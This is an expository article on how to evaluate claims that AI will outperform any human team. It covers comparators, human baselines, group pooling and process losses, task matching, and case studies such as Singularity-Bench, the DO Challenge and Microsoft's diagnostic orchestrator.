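# Claims that AI will outperform anything a human team could build, and what such comparisons require

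## The claim and the parts of a comparison

Researchers have compared artificial intelligence with human experts since the field's early decades, at first mostly in games such as chess. By 2026 the comparisons covered medical diagnosis, mathematics, scientific research and the engineering of AI itself, and AI had won many of them. Some developers, researchers and commentators now go further and claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build, whether in one field or in all of them. No single test can settle this claim, because it covers systems that nobody has built yet. Evidence for it has to come from narrower comparisons between an AI and particular people, or something people have made. How strongly a comparison supports the claim depends on how the researchers set it up.

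*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems six engineering jobs involved in producing a new AI, such as training a language model from scratch, and compared the results with established software that research and engineering communities had developed. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human-built software in five jobs and roughly matched it in the other. For one job, Opus 5.5 had twelve hours to write an inference engine, the program that receives users' requests, runs a finished model on them and returns the answers. In a replay of recorded traffic, its engine earned a simulated $11.52 per hour of processor time, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used engine.

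The result is strong, and Opus 5.5 could not have prepared for the exact sessions in the replay, because a hidden random seed determined them. But no person competed. The human side consisted of programs, including Claude Code, an Anthropic coding tool that Opus 5.5 itself worked through. Zhou and colleagues ran SGLang from its published recipe, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform if an expert spent twelve hours fitting it to this traffic. It also leaves open what the two engines cost to make, and whether a company would trust the new one with paying customers or with a different model.

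### Four claims of rising strength

When an AI scores higher than some experts on a test, the plainest claim is that it did better than those people on that test. Anthropic made roughly this claim when it wrote that Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours. The scores are the evidence, and the main things to check are that both sides took the same test and that the gap is too large to be luck.

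It takes more to show that an AI does better than typical experts. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their AI agents "outperform human researchers". The sentence gives no number of people and no time limit. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (2026) describes a tool that was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Both comparisons are with whole professions. A test can support such a claim only if the people who took it resemble the profession's other members in skill and effort, and worked under something like their normal conditions.

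Percentiles are a common way to express such claims. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Every level compares the AI with individuals, so an AI at the top level would outperform each living person but might still fall short of what a thousand of them had built together over ten years.

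A claim that AI has beaten the best existing human work compares it with what people have already achieved, such as a record, a published algorithm or a program that companies depend on. Zhou and colleagues aimed at this level. Supporting such a claim also requires finding the best existing work and running it as well as its makers would. Researchers choose very different standards for this comparison. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a collection of computer science research problems, grades most of its tasks against the code released with the original papers. Among the older tests it surveys, one measures AI against a human speed record and another against a naive, unoptimised server. Beating that server would be almost no evidence that AI had beaten the best human work.

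The sweeping claim extends beyond all existing work to anything humans could build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, comes close to giving it an exact meaning. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Each group would have tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and the AI should also finish about ten times faster. The date limit matters because people with better tools can do more. Human teams built today's AI models, and a team with no limit on its tools could win any contest by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. "Anything a human team could build" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tools the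 humans may use.

Nobody is likely to run the contest that Genewein and colleagues describe. AI developers can outperform existing work for years without facing the kind of rival that contest requires. Existing work shows what people have done, which may be well short of what they could do.

### Doing a task and building a system that does it

Outperforming every person at a task is different from outperforming anything people could build to do it. Stockfish is a chess program that people wrote, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* lists it among the systems that outperform every human. A general-purpose AI model could beat the world champion at chess and still lose to Stockfish. The claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build therefore requires a comparison with Stockfish and with any stronger program a team could write given more time.

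Some tests measure building directly. *AgentSWE* (2026) gives an AI a requirement, some starting material and a set of example cases, has it build another AI system, and grades that system on cases the builder never saw. Mistakes during building don't matter if the system works, but it has to work repeatedly, without its builder's help, on inputs the builder did not foresee. A high score at diagnosing patients or solving equations is only weak evidence that an AI can build such a system.

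### Reports and forecasts

Much of the strongest language is about the future. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, warning of a superintelligence he expects soon that is "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The quoted phrase does not specify a test that could measure a factor of 1,000. Dataquest's *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* reports a similar forecast from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects superintelligence to eventually do better research than "our best scientists" and says early forms of it could arrive within two years.

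Measurements of current systems do not settle whether forecasts like these are correct, because the systems may improve before the forecast date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that soon after 2027 AI may be better than nearly every person at nearly every task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) reports this forecast alongside findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The forecast and the findings could both be right. The failure rate describes systems that researchers had tested by April 2026, and the article also cites evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

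### The parts of a comparison

Most of these comparisons use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The system tested is often an agent, which is a model (a trained network that reads text and produces more text) that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor. A program called a scaffold (many researchers say "harness") organises the model's calls, tools and memory.

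The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. Zhou and colleagues rated each agent on an index where 1 means parity, on average, with the human-built software. The model GLM 5.3 scored 0.656 in Claude Code but only 0.373 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better in Codex, scoring 0.697 against 0.487 in Claude Code. Each score therefore measures a model and scaffold together, and other settings affect it too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much faster agents can make scientific programs run, also had to set how much reasoning effort each agent would request.

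A comparison has six parts. The table shows them for the inference engine that Opus 5.5 wrote.

| Part | Meaning | The inference engine |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | The person, team or human-built system that the AI has to beat | SGLang, as its published recipe configures it |
| Task | The problem, with the information, tools and constraints that each side gets | Serve one model of 320 billion parameters to coding agents from four processors; the AI had no internet access |
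| Budget | What each side spends in hours, money or attempts | For the AI, 12 hours and about 140 dollars in model fees, plus processor time; for SGLang's developers, no figure |
| Scorer | The procedure, program or judge that turns a submission into a score | Simulated income from completed requests, with a minimum accuracy on mathematics problems |
| Test material | The cases on which the scorer runs | 16 sessions out of 393 recordings |
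| Setting of use | The place where the result is supposed to matter | Commercial serving, which a 15-minute replay stands in for |

The comparator here is a program. When people take the test themselves, their measured performance is called a human baseline, though Zhou and colleagues also use the term for human-built programs. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI. They apply this criticism to "super-human" claims in particular.

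A test can include only tasks that can be scored. *Accelerate Bench* keeps a program only if its output can be checked against scientific tolerances and its speed can be compared with the original version's, and it dropped three candidates that could not be scored. Tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as writing a formal proof or a program with good tests, are called verifiable tasks. Benchmarks favour them for practical reasons, so a long list of benchmark wins is a lopsided sample of human work that leaves out much of what is hard to score.

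A side that has practised on the test questions can score well without being good at the job, so researchers use a held-out test, made of material that was not used to build, tune or choose the thing being tested. In the language-training job, for instance, Zhou and colleagues scored each model on 4,007 documents kept out of the training data.

Once there is a score, it is easy to forget the setting in which a system will be used. In September 2026, two months before *Singularity-Bench* appeared, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The company's internal measures also showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. This is compatible with the *Singularity-Bench* results, because Zhou and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 six well-defined objectives with ready-made scores.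 A research engineer also has to work out which objectives are worth pursuing and deal with the system after it is built.

### Which decisions need which claim

Most practical decisions don't require proof that AI will outperform anything a human team could build. A company that wants to hand over a piece of work needs to know whether the AI does better than the people it could actually hire, at an acceptable price and in the company's own setting. It would be a mistake to dismiss a well-run comparison because it doesn't prove the broader claim.

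A funder deciding whether to keep paying engineers to improve software like SGLang faces a harder comparison, because the AI has to be measured against both the best existing human work and whatever the team could add to it with another year's funding. If the funder accepts too early that AI will outperform anything a human team could build, the team disbands, and there is no new work from it that later AI systems might have been tested against.

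Regulators need terms that hold up in a dispute. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, both leaders of OpenAI, want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Someone would have to measure those steps. Evaluators already take care to state what a test can settle. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release, it named the two main claims it was assessing, both about whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, and said it was not checking the model against the thresholds in Anthropic's policies. Anyone setting a limit on superintelligence would have to specify the comparator, tasks and scorer just as precisely. The top step on the percentile scale is an AI that beats every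 individual, but by Genewein and colleagues' definition it is an AI that beats an entire research field. A great deal of AI development could take place between the two.

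## Who counts as the human team

A headline might use "humans" to mean one person, an entire research field, or any of several comparators in between. An AI can beat some of these and lose to others on the same test.

People who answer an advertisement are the easiest to recruit, and they approximate a random sample of some population. A typical expert ranks near the middle of a profession. The best expert is the one who would score highest, but researchers often can't identify that person or persuade them to take part. Groups vary even more. In a group that pools answers, people work separately and someone combines their results or chooses among them. In a team that works together, the members talk and divide up the job. An institution, such as the engineers who have maintained a program for years, also has its own tools, records and experience with past failures. Any of these people may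 use AI.

A human score that pools many people's results can easily be mistaken for one person's score. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a listed human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this means at least two people solved at least part of each task, out of the nine or ten who tried it on average. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks that the leaderboard uses to rank AI systems. An AI could therefore fall short of the "human baseline" and still outperform every person who has taken the test.

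### How many people, and which ones

Wei and colleagues reviewed their 115 human baselines using a checklist they developed from a survey of measurement theory and research on AI evaluation. The checklist contains recommendations for designing, running and reporting a baseline, and researchers can also use it before they recruit anyone. Even a well-run baseline is of little use to readers if the paper doesn't describe who took part.

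The number of participants limits what a baseline can show about the top of a profession. Suppose researchers draw 28 people at random from a field, the same number as in Anthropic's comparison with safety researchers. The chance that none of them is in the top 1% is 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the researchers would need about 300 people. A small sample can be enough to show that an AI beats the average expert by a wide margin, but to compare it with the best expert, researchers have to seek that person out.

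Recruitment determines whom the sample represents. A mailing list reaches people with time to spare, and a competition attracts people who think they might win. Job titles are only a rough guide to expertise, since a biologist may never have done the analysis a test requires. Pay affects effort, because people who get the same fee for any answer have little reason to keep checking their work. Without details of recruitment, experience and pay, a reader can't tell whether the AI beat skilled people who were trying hard or beginners who made little effort.

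### What pooling adds

Suppose five people each attempt a problem, and each has a 0.3 probability of solving it, independently of the others. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the team can recognise a right answer when one member finds it, the team succeeds 83% of the time. Now suppose that nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the team succeeds only if at least three of its five members are right. The probability of that is

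10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

So the same five people succeed either 83% or 16% of the time. In the second case, they would do better to pick one member at random and accept that person's answer.

The arithmetic is the same for repeated attempts by an AI. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts will solve it 83% of the time if it gets five attempts and a reliable way to check them, such as a program that verifies proofs. With 21 attempts, the rate is 99.9%. If the right answer instead needs a strict majority of the 21, the rate falls to about 3%, although wrong answers often differ from one another, so the most common answer can be right with far fewer votes. An AI with five checked attempts could therefore score 83% against 30% for a person with one attempt, even if the two are equally able on each attempt. This comparison also leaves out the cost of the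 extra attempts.

Attempts at the same problem are rarely independent. If everyone can solve the same 30% of the problems in a test and nobody can solve the rest, five attempts are no better than one. People with the same training tend to share blind spots, and so do repeated runs of the same model. The more their failures overlap, the further their combined success rate falls below what it would be if the attempts were independent.

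Recognising a correct answer also takes skill, and how much depends on the problem. Amir, Amir and colleagues (*The more the merrier?*, 2018) gave 296 people one of two types of puzzle. One asked for a closed route that visits every point in a network exactly once, and the other asked for the winning move in a game played on a network. Just under a fifth solved the hard version of each. Participants then judged a correct solution, a wrong one and their own. Among those who had failed the hard version of their puzzle, 88% accepted the correct solution to the route puzzle and 36% accepted the correct solution to the game.

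Amir and colleagues used these rates to simulate larger groups in which a majority had to endorse the right answer. Groups working on the route puzzle kept improving as they grew, but groups working on the game peaked at twelve members and then got worse. In the model, a member solves the problem with probability *p*, and a member who fails can still judge a proposed solution correctly with probability *v*. If members who solve it always judge correctly, a randomly chosen member judges correctly with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*. Adding members keeps helping only when this is above one half. If *p* is 0.3, *v* has to be above 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Amir and colleagues suggest getting around this limit by having a separate group of experts choose among the solutions.

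The claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build has to account for the fact that some work is much easier to check than other work. When people can easily spot a right answer, a large group is a far stronger rival than any of its members. Comparing an AI with one expert at a time is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against such a group.

### Teams that work together

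The calculations so far describe people who work separately. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses, the losses from poor coordination and weaker motivation. The potential depends on how the task combines the members' work. Contributions add up in an additive task, only the best one counts in a disjunctive task, and the worst one sets the result in a conjunctive task. The 83% in the example is the potential of five people on a disjunctive task.

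Psychologists measure process losses by comparing interacting groups with nominal groups. Members of a nominal group work alone, and the researchers pool their results and count duplicates once. Most of the classic experiments used brainstorming. Alex Osborn, who promoted the method, claimed that an average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared the two kinds of group. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

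The evidence on quality was more mixed. Nominal groups had higher total quality in all six studies that measured it, but total quality depends heavily on the number of ideas, and other measures showed no consistent pattern. In their own experiments, Diehl and Stroebe traced most of the loss to production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time and the others may forget or drop their ideas while they wait. A later meta-analysis with a similar title, *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1991), found losses in both quantity and quality, with greater losses in larger groups.

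Even teams that have practised together fall short of the pooling formula. Shpurov, Vlasova and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, tested 24 teams of three quiz players who had played together for at least a year. The teams solved 73.7% of a set of visual puzzles, while one member working alone solved 56.3%. By the formula, three people with that individual success rate should solve 1 − 0.437³, or about 91.6%. Shpurov and colleagues call the shortfall a process loss. Some of it may instead come from the formula's assumption that players fail independently, since a puzzle that one player can't solve will often be too hard for the other two. The conditions were also unusual, because one player lay in a brain scanner and had to stay silent for ten seconds of every problem.

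A stricter standard requires a team to beat its own best member. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, call this strong synergy, and use weak synergy for a team that beats only its members' average. They note that groups often struggle to achieve either. But Amir and colleagues cite experiments in which groups outperformed the best individuals at breaking letter-to-number codes.

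Better organisation can recover some of what a team loses. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, describes the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each member privately writes down an opinion and the reasons for it, a moderator circulates an anonymous summary, and the members revise their opinions until they agree or reach a set stopping point. On a variety of tasks, this method has led to better decisions than free discussion. An evaluator who has five experts talk freely for an hour may therefore be comparing the AI with a weaker team than the same experts could have been if better organised.

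### Teams of AI agents

AI agents that work in groups have process losses too. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss openly for four rounds and took the majority's final answer. In one task, borrowed from research on human groups, the team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent received the official reasoning behind the right ranking. Even when the others knew which agent was the expert, the team's error was 82% larger than the expert's. Agents tended to propose a position halfway between the expert's view and everyone else's, and the teams that compromised most did worst. Larger teams fell further behind the expert. But compromising also limited the damage from an agent told to sabotage the ranking.

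These experiments used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Pappu and colleagues also write that human teams, unlike AI teams, perform as well as their expert once they know who the expert is. But they took the human results from earlier psychology studies and didn't test people alongside the models.

The paper's best-known figures come from a second set of tests, in which teams of stronger models scored 6.3% to 41.1% below a reference score on five question-and-answer benchmarks. The reference counts a question as solved if at least one member answered it correctly, so it is the score a team would get if it always recognised a right answer, not the score of its best member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the reference was 47.5%, the best single model scored 29% and the team scored 28%. When the team was told which member was strongest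 on each question, it scored 36%. With that help, teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

The result is therefore less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Without help, the teams roughly equalled their best member on four benchmarks and scored well below it on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems (63% against 73.5%). Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Still, a team's performance has to be measured, whether its members are people or AIs. Nobody can assume that a thousand copies of an expert-level AI would perform like a thousand well-coordinated experts.

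### Ideas in twelve minutes

In the largest recent comparison of AI and human teams, the AI teams clearly won. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, collected 4,541 ideas from teams of AI agents and 341 from human teams on six problems. Some were practical, such as reducing plastic waste or retaining employees, and others were deliberately strange, such as a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry".

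Five trained judges rated each idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. Hu and colleagues converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score. AI teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the average AI idea would score higher than about 93% of the human ones. The difference came almost entirely from novelty, because the two sides' ideas were about equally useful.

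This result is hard to dismiss because AI teams won on all six problems, the judges agreed with one another fairly well, and Hu and colleagues registered their main analyses before collecting data. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea, human or AI, in the same plain style at about 100 words, so that the judges would not recognise an AI by its prose. A drawback is that the judges never saw the human teams' original text.

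The human teams were a convenience sample. Hu and colleagues recruited 462 people through university mailing lists and a research participation system, and paid each £15 for about an hour. The participants' average age was 28, and just over half were students. They formed 114 teams of three or six, and each team had up to 12 minutes to discuss a problem and submit one idea. Participants working on the supply-chain problem were not required to know anything about supply chains.

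People also tend to do badly in this format. A team talking for 12 minutes suffers from production blocking, because members must wait their turn to share ideas. The study didn't include a human nominal group, in which people work alone and then pool their ideas. Such a group might have narrowed the gap, but we can't estimate by how much from this study. The AI side didn't need a team to win, since single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, well above the human teams.

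Hu and colleagues also report that the best AI idea scored 58% higher than the best human idea. There were 13 times as many AI ideas as human ones, so AI would likely have some advantage at the very top even if the two sides were equally creative. AI also led on a fairer measure, the score that the top 5% of each side's ideas exceeded, which was 0.47 for AI and 0.31 for humans.

The study is good evidence that AI teams have more creative ideas than groups of mostly young, educated volunteers with a few minutes to talk. The models were GPT-4.1, o3 and others from 2025, so current ones may do better. The study doesn't show how AI teams would compare with a product-design firm that had a month and a client's budget, although "human teams" in the title covers both kinds of team.

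### Twenty teams and a million molecules

The DO Challenge used more skilled people and gave them much more time. Deep Origin, a company that develops AI for drug discovery, built this test around one million poses, each a way a particular molecule might sit inside a target protein. Every pose has a hidden score. Competitors can ask for the scores of up to 100,000 poses and then submit a list of 3,000, and they can submit three times. Their result is the share of the 1,000 best poses that their list contains.

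For the human side, Deep Origin held an open competition in 2025. More than 40 teams applied, the company selected 24 for their experience in machine learning and software engineering, and 20 competed. Each had ten hours and the same powerful processor. Separately, two machine-learning experts with backgrounds in drug discovery, who had not seen the task before, wrote their own solutions. The company's AI system, Deep Thought, took the same test.

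| Competitor in 2025 | Time | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 20 teams | Ten hours | 16.4% |
| A team that carried on after the competition | More than ten hours | 37.2% |
| First expert | Ten hours | 33.6% |
| Second expert | No limit | 77.8% |
| Deep Thought | Ten hours | 33.5% |

Deep Thought's score was twice the best team's, about the same as the first expert's, and less than half the second expert's. Anyone reporting the result could have truthfully written that AI had beaten, matched or lost to humans, depending on the comparison they chose.

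The competition score is weak evidence about what people can do. A competitor who requested scores for 100,000 random poses would find about a tenth of the best 1,000, and so could score around 10% without any predictive model. The winning team scored only slightly higher. Teams selected for general machine learning experience evidently could not do this job well in ten hours, whereas one person with the right background doubled their score in the same time.

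In 2026 Deep Origin ran the test again with newer models. All six runs with Claude Opus 5 beat Deep Thought's earlier score, and the best reached 92.2%. Two later runs, with a revised scaffold, scored 89.2% and 91.3%. Five runs in total scored above the second expert's 77.8%, the highest human score on record for the task.

Deep Origin has a stake in the outcome because it designed the test, built Deep Thought, ran both rounds and is developing an AI scientist for drug discovery. Its report nonetheless discloses the main weaknesses. The test and some sample solutions had been public since April 2025, so the models in the rerun, which were released later, might have learned from them. Exposure alone probably doesn't explain the jump, because Claude Opus 4.5, also released after publication, scored only about 27% to 31% in three runs.

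The human scores were also not updated for the comparison with the new models. They dated from 2025, and the top one came from one person. Nobody knows how far above 77.8% a group of such experts would have scored, or how they would have done with a year to improve their methods.

### When the human team uses AI

Many of the 20 teams in the DO Challenge used AI coding assistants, which the rules allowed. Deep Origin therefore describes the result as a comparison of complete ways of working, not of AI with people on their own. The AI result also depended on human work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted nothing in four attempts with its old scaffold, then scored 70.7% and 74.8% in two runs after engineers revised the scaffold. People took no part in those two runs, but their changes had allowed the model to finish.

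Suppose a team of people using the newest AI beats every score that an AI has achieved alone. A sceptic of the claim that AI will outperform any human team could count this as a win for humans, and a supporter could reply that the AI did the work. Settling the disagreement requires testing the same AI without the people. If it does just as well alone, the people added nothing to the score. If the team does better, its members contributed something the AI lacked, and the AI alone hasn't outperformed what a human team can produce with the tools of its day.

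A mixed team of people and AI can always submit the AI's own answer, so with enough time it need never do worse than the AI alone. It loses only when people replace good answers with bad ones or slow the work down. If an AI alone beats people using the same AI, that is evidence of how well those people used it in the time they had. It does not establish the most that a better team could do with it.

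Adding AI to a human team can help or hinder it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of medical evidence appraisal in which people and AI together reached 89% to 96% accuracy on systematic reviews and outperformed either alone. It also cites research in which adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that tests of AI against people push development in the wrong direction. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so a benchmark that rewards AI for working alone encourages them to build replacements for workers rather than systems that ask good questions, admit uncertainty or help people learn. A more accurate model can even make a team perform worse, because people may find it harder to predict when a more complex model will be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues want developers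 to measure how much more people achieve with an AI than without it. As a first experiment, they propose giving real software problems to people alone, AI alone, people and AI working together live, and people and AI taking turns.

Such tests are slow and expensive, and people vary in skill and motivation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can share testing platforms and save the full tests for systems close to release, and that psychologists already have methods for handling variation between people. Skill at using AI is harder to deal with. A mixed team may lose because its members don't know how to work with the model, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this skill has to come first.

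The best reply to their proposal is that we sometimes need to know how AI performs alone. A self-driving car has to be safe with nobody at the wheel, however well it might do with an attentive driver. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, and would keep standalone tests as a cheap first stage. The claim that AI will outperform anything a human team could build is also about AI working without people, so a mixed team's score can't replace the AI's own. It can serve as the human side of the comparison if the evaluator names the AI the team used and reports that AI's score alone. For the DO Challenge, that would mean giving Claude Opus 5 to the expert who reached 77.8% and seeing whether the two together could beat the 92.2% that Opus 5 reached alone.

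## Giving both sides the same task

Giving Claude Opus 5 to the DO Challenge's expert would change that person's tools and nothing else about the test. Unless evaluators can control every condition of a comparison this way, they can't tell whether a gap in scores comes from the competitors or from differences in their test conditions.

A task is matched when both sides get the same problem, information, tools, constraints and scoring. The problem is the set of cases and the kind of answer required. Information is what a competitor can find out about each case, and tools are aids such as textbooks, search engines and calculators. Constraints are rules about how to work, including limits on time and money. Scoring covers the grader, the standard and what the grader knows about who wrote the answer. The table uses medical diagnosis to show how a mismatch in each condition can help either side.

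| Condition | A mismatch that helps the AI | A mismatch that helps the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The AI picks from five possible diseases, while doctors have to name one unprompted | Doctors skip cases outside their specialty, while the AI has to answer all of them |
| Information | The AI reads a finished record, while doctors see only the notes from the patient's arrival | Doctors examine the patient, while the AI reads a short summary |
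| Tools | Doctors have to do without the reference works they use every day | Doctors may search the web, while the AI can't |
| Constraints | Doctors have to question patients through a typed chat they have never used | The AI has to stop after three questions, while doctors can ask as many as they like |
| Scoring | Graders reward long, polished answers | Graders know which answers came from a machine and mark them down |

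If one mismatch in the task favours the AI and another favours the humans, we can't assume they cancel out, because the final scores don't show how large either one is. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate claims about an algorithm depend on measuring people rigorously on the same task.

### Performance and competence

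People can know how to do something and still fail a test of it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) explains such failures with a distinction from cognitive science. Competence is the knowledge or capacity a person or machine has, and performance is how they use it under particular conditions. A native speaker who fails to follow a very long sentence has run out of memory but still knows the grammar. A low test score can likewise reflect the test's conditions more than ability.

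Firestone's main examples come from image recognition. Researchers can produce patterns of static or stripes that a vision program labels with high confidence as a baseball or a penguin, which looks like a mistake no person would make. But the program has to choose from a fixed list of objects, and "stripes" may not be on it. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess which label the program had chosen. They guessed correctly far more often than chance. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision therefore came from limiting the program, but not people, to a fixed list of labels.

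To make comparisons fairer, Firestone recommends limiting machines in the ways people are limited, limiting people in the ways machines are limited, and adapting tasks to suit each side. These steps can keep a result from misrepresenting either side's ability. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in the DO Challenge before engineers revised its scaffold were a poor measure of its ability. A doctor's score without textbooks may be just as poor a measure of the doctor's ability.

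Comparisons can also give people too much credit. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. Someone who blames the conditions for every human defeat is close to this habit. The remedy is to change the suspected condition and measure again. For example, if doctors took the test without a textbook, they could retake it with one, and any rise in their score would show how much of the gap the missing book explains.

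### Doctors with and without reference works

Microsoft's research on diagnosis comes close to this experiment. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step test. The journal published the cases between 2017 and 2025 to teach doctors about difficult patients. A competitor starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis.

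A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the competitor asks for. If the competitor orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the competitor was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

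The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a scaffold in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. The human side was 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same Gatekeeper as the AI, but Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources.

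| Competitor in 2025 | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without reference works | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are estimates for visits and tests, based on an American health system's prices. Running the model added only about 15 cents per case. OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy without the simulated panel, so most of the lead over the doctors came from the model itself. The panel mainly made it possible to reach similar accuracy with far less testing.

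The doctors and the AI had the same starting summaries, the same source of further information and the same grader. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI's figures cover all 304. This mismatch didn't help the AI, which tended to do better on the newest cases.

The ban on outside sources is harder to dismiss. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for it, because the cases are published online and a doctor with a search engine might have found the answers. The AI couldn't search either, but the ban disadvantaged the doctors more, because they routinely look things up, while a language model retains much of the medical literature from its training.

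The instructions may have lowered the doctors' scores too. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked participants to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which rewards speed. The doctors averaged 11.8 minutes per case, but even the most accurate doctor scored only 41%, lower than GPT-4o.

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described its system's success rate as "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious review of AI's performance against experts, discounts this result because the cases were extreme, the generalist physicians could not consult search engines or colleagues, and Microsoft was evaluating its own system.

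In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a new version of the study, which included doctors who could consult textbooks and online references. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases in this version, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Generalist physicians scored 36% with references and 22% without. Revell described the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

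Access to references therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap and reduced the AI's advantage from a factor of almost four to a factor of 2.3. The AI still won, but much of its original lead depended on keeping doctors away from their reference works. Few comparisons show so clearly which part of the result depended on such a restriction.

The new version also included more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper setting reached 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

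Several differences remained. Each doctor worked alone, while the AI could simulate a panel. Microsoft tested no specialist teams, though in practice a generalist would refer many of the complex patients to a specialist. The simulation also reduced the physical examination to a line of text, so doctors got no credit for what they might notice at the bedside. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

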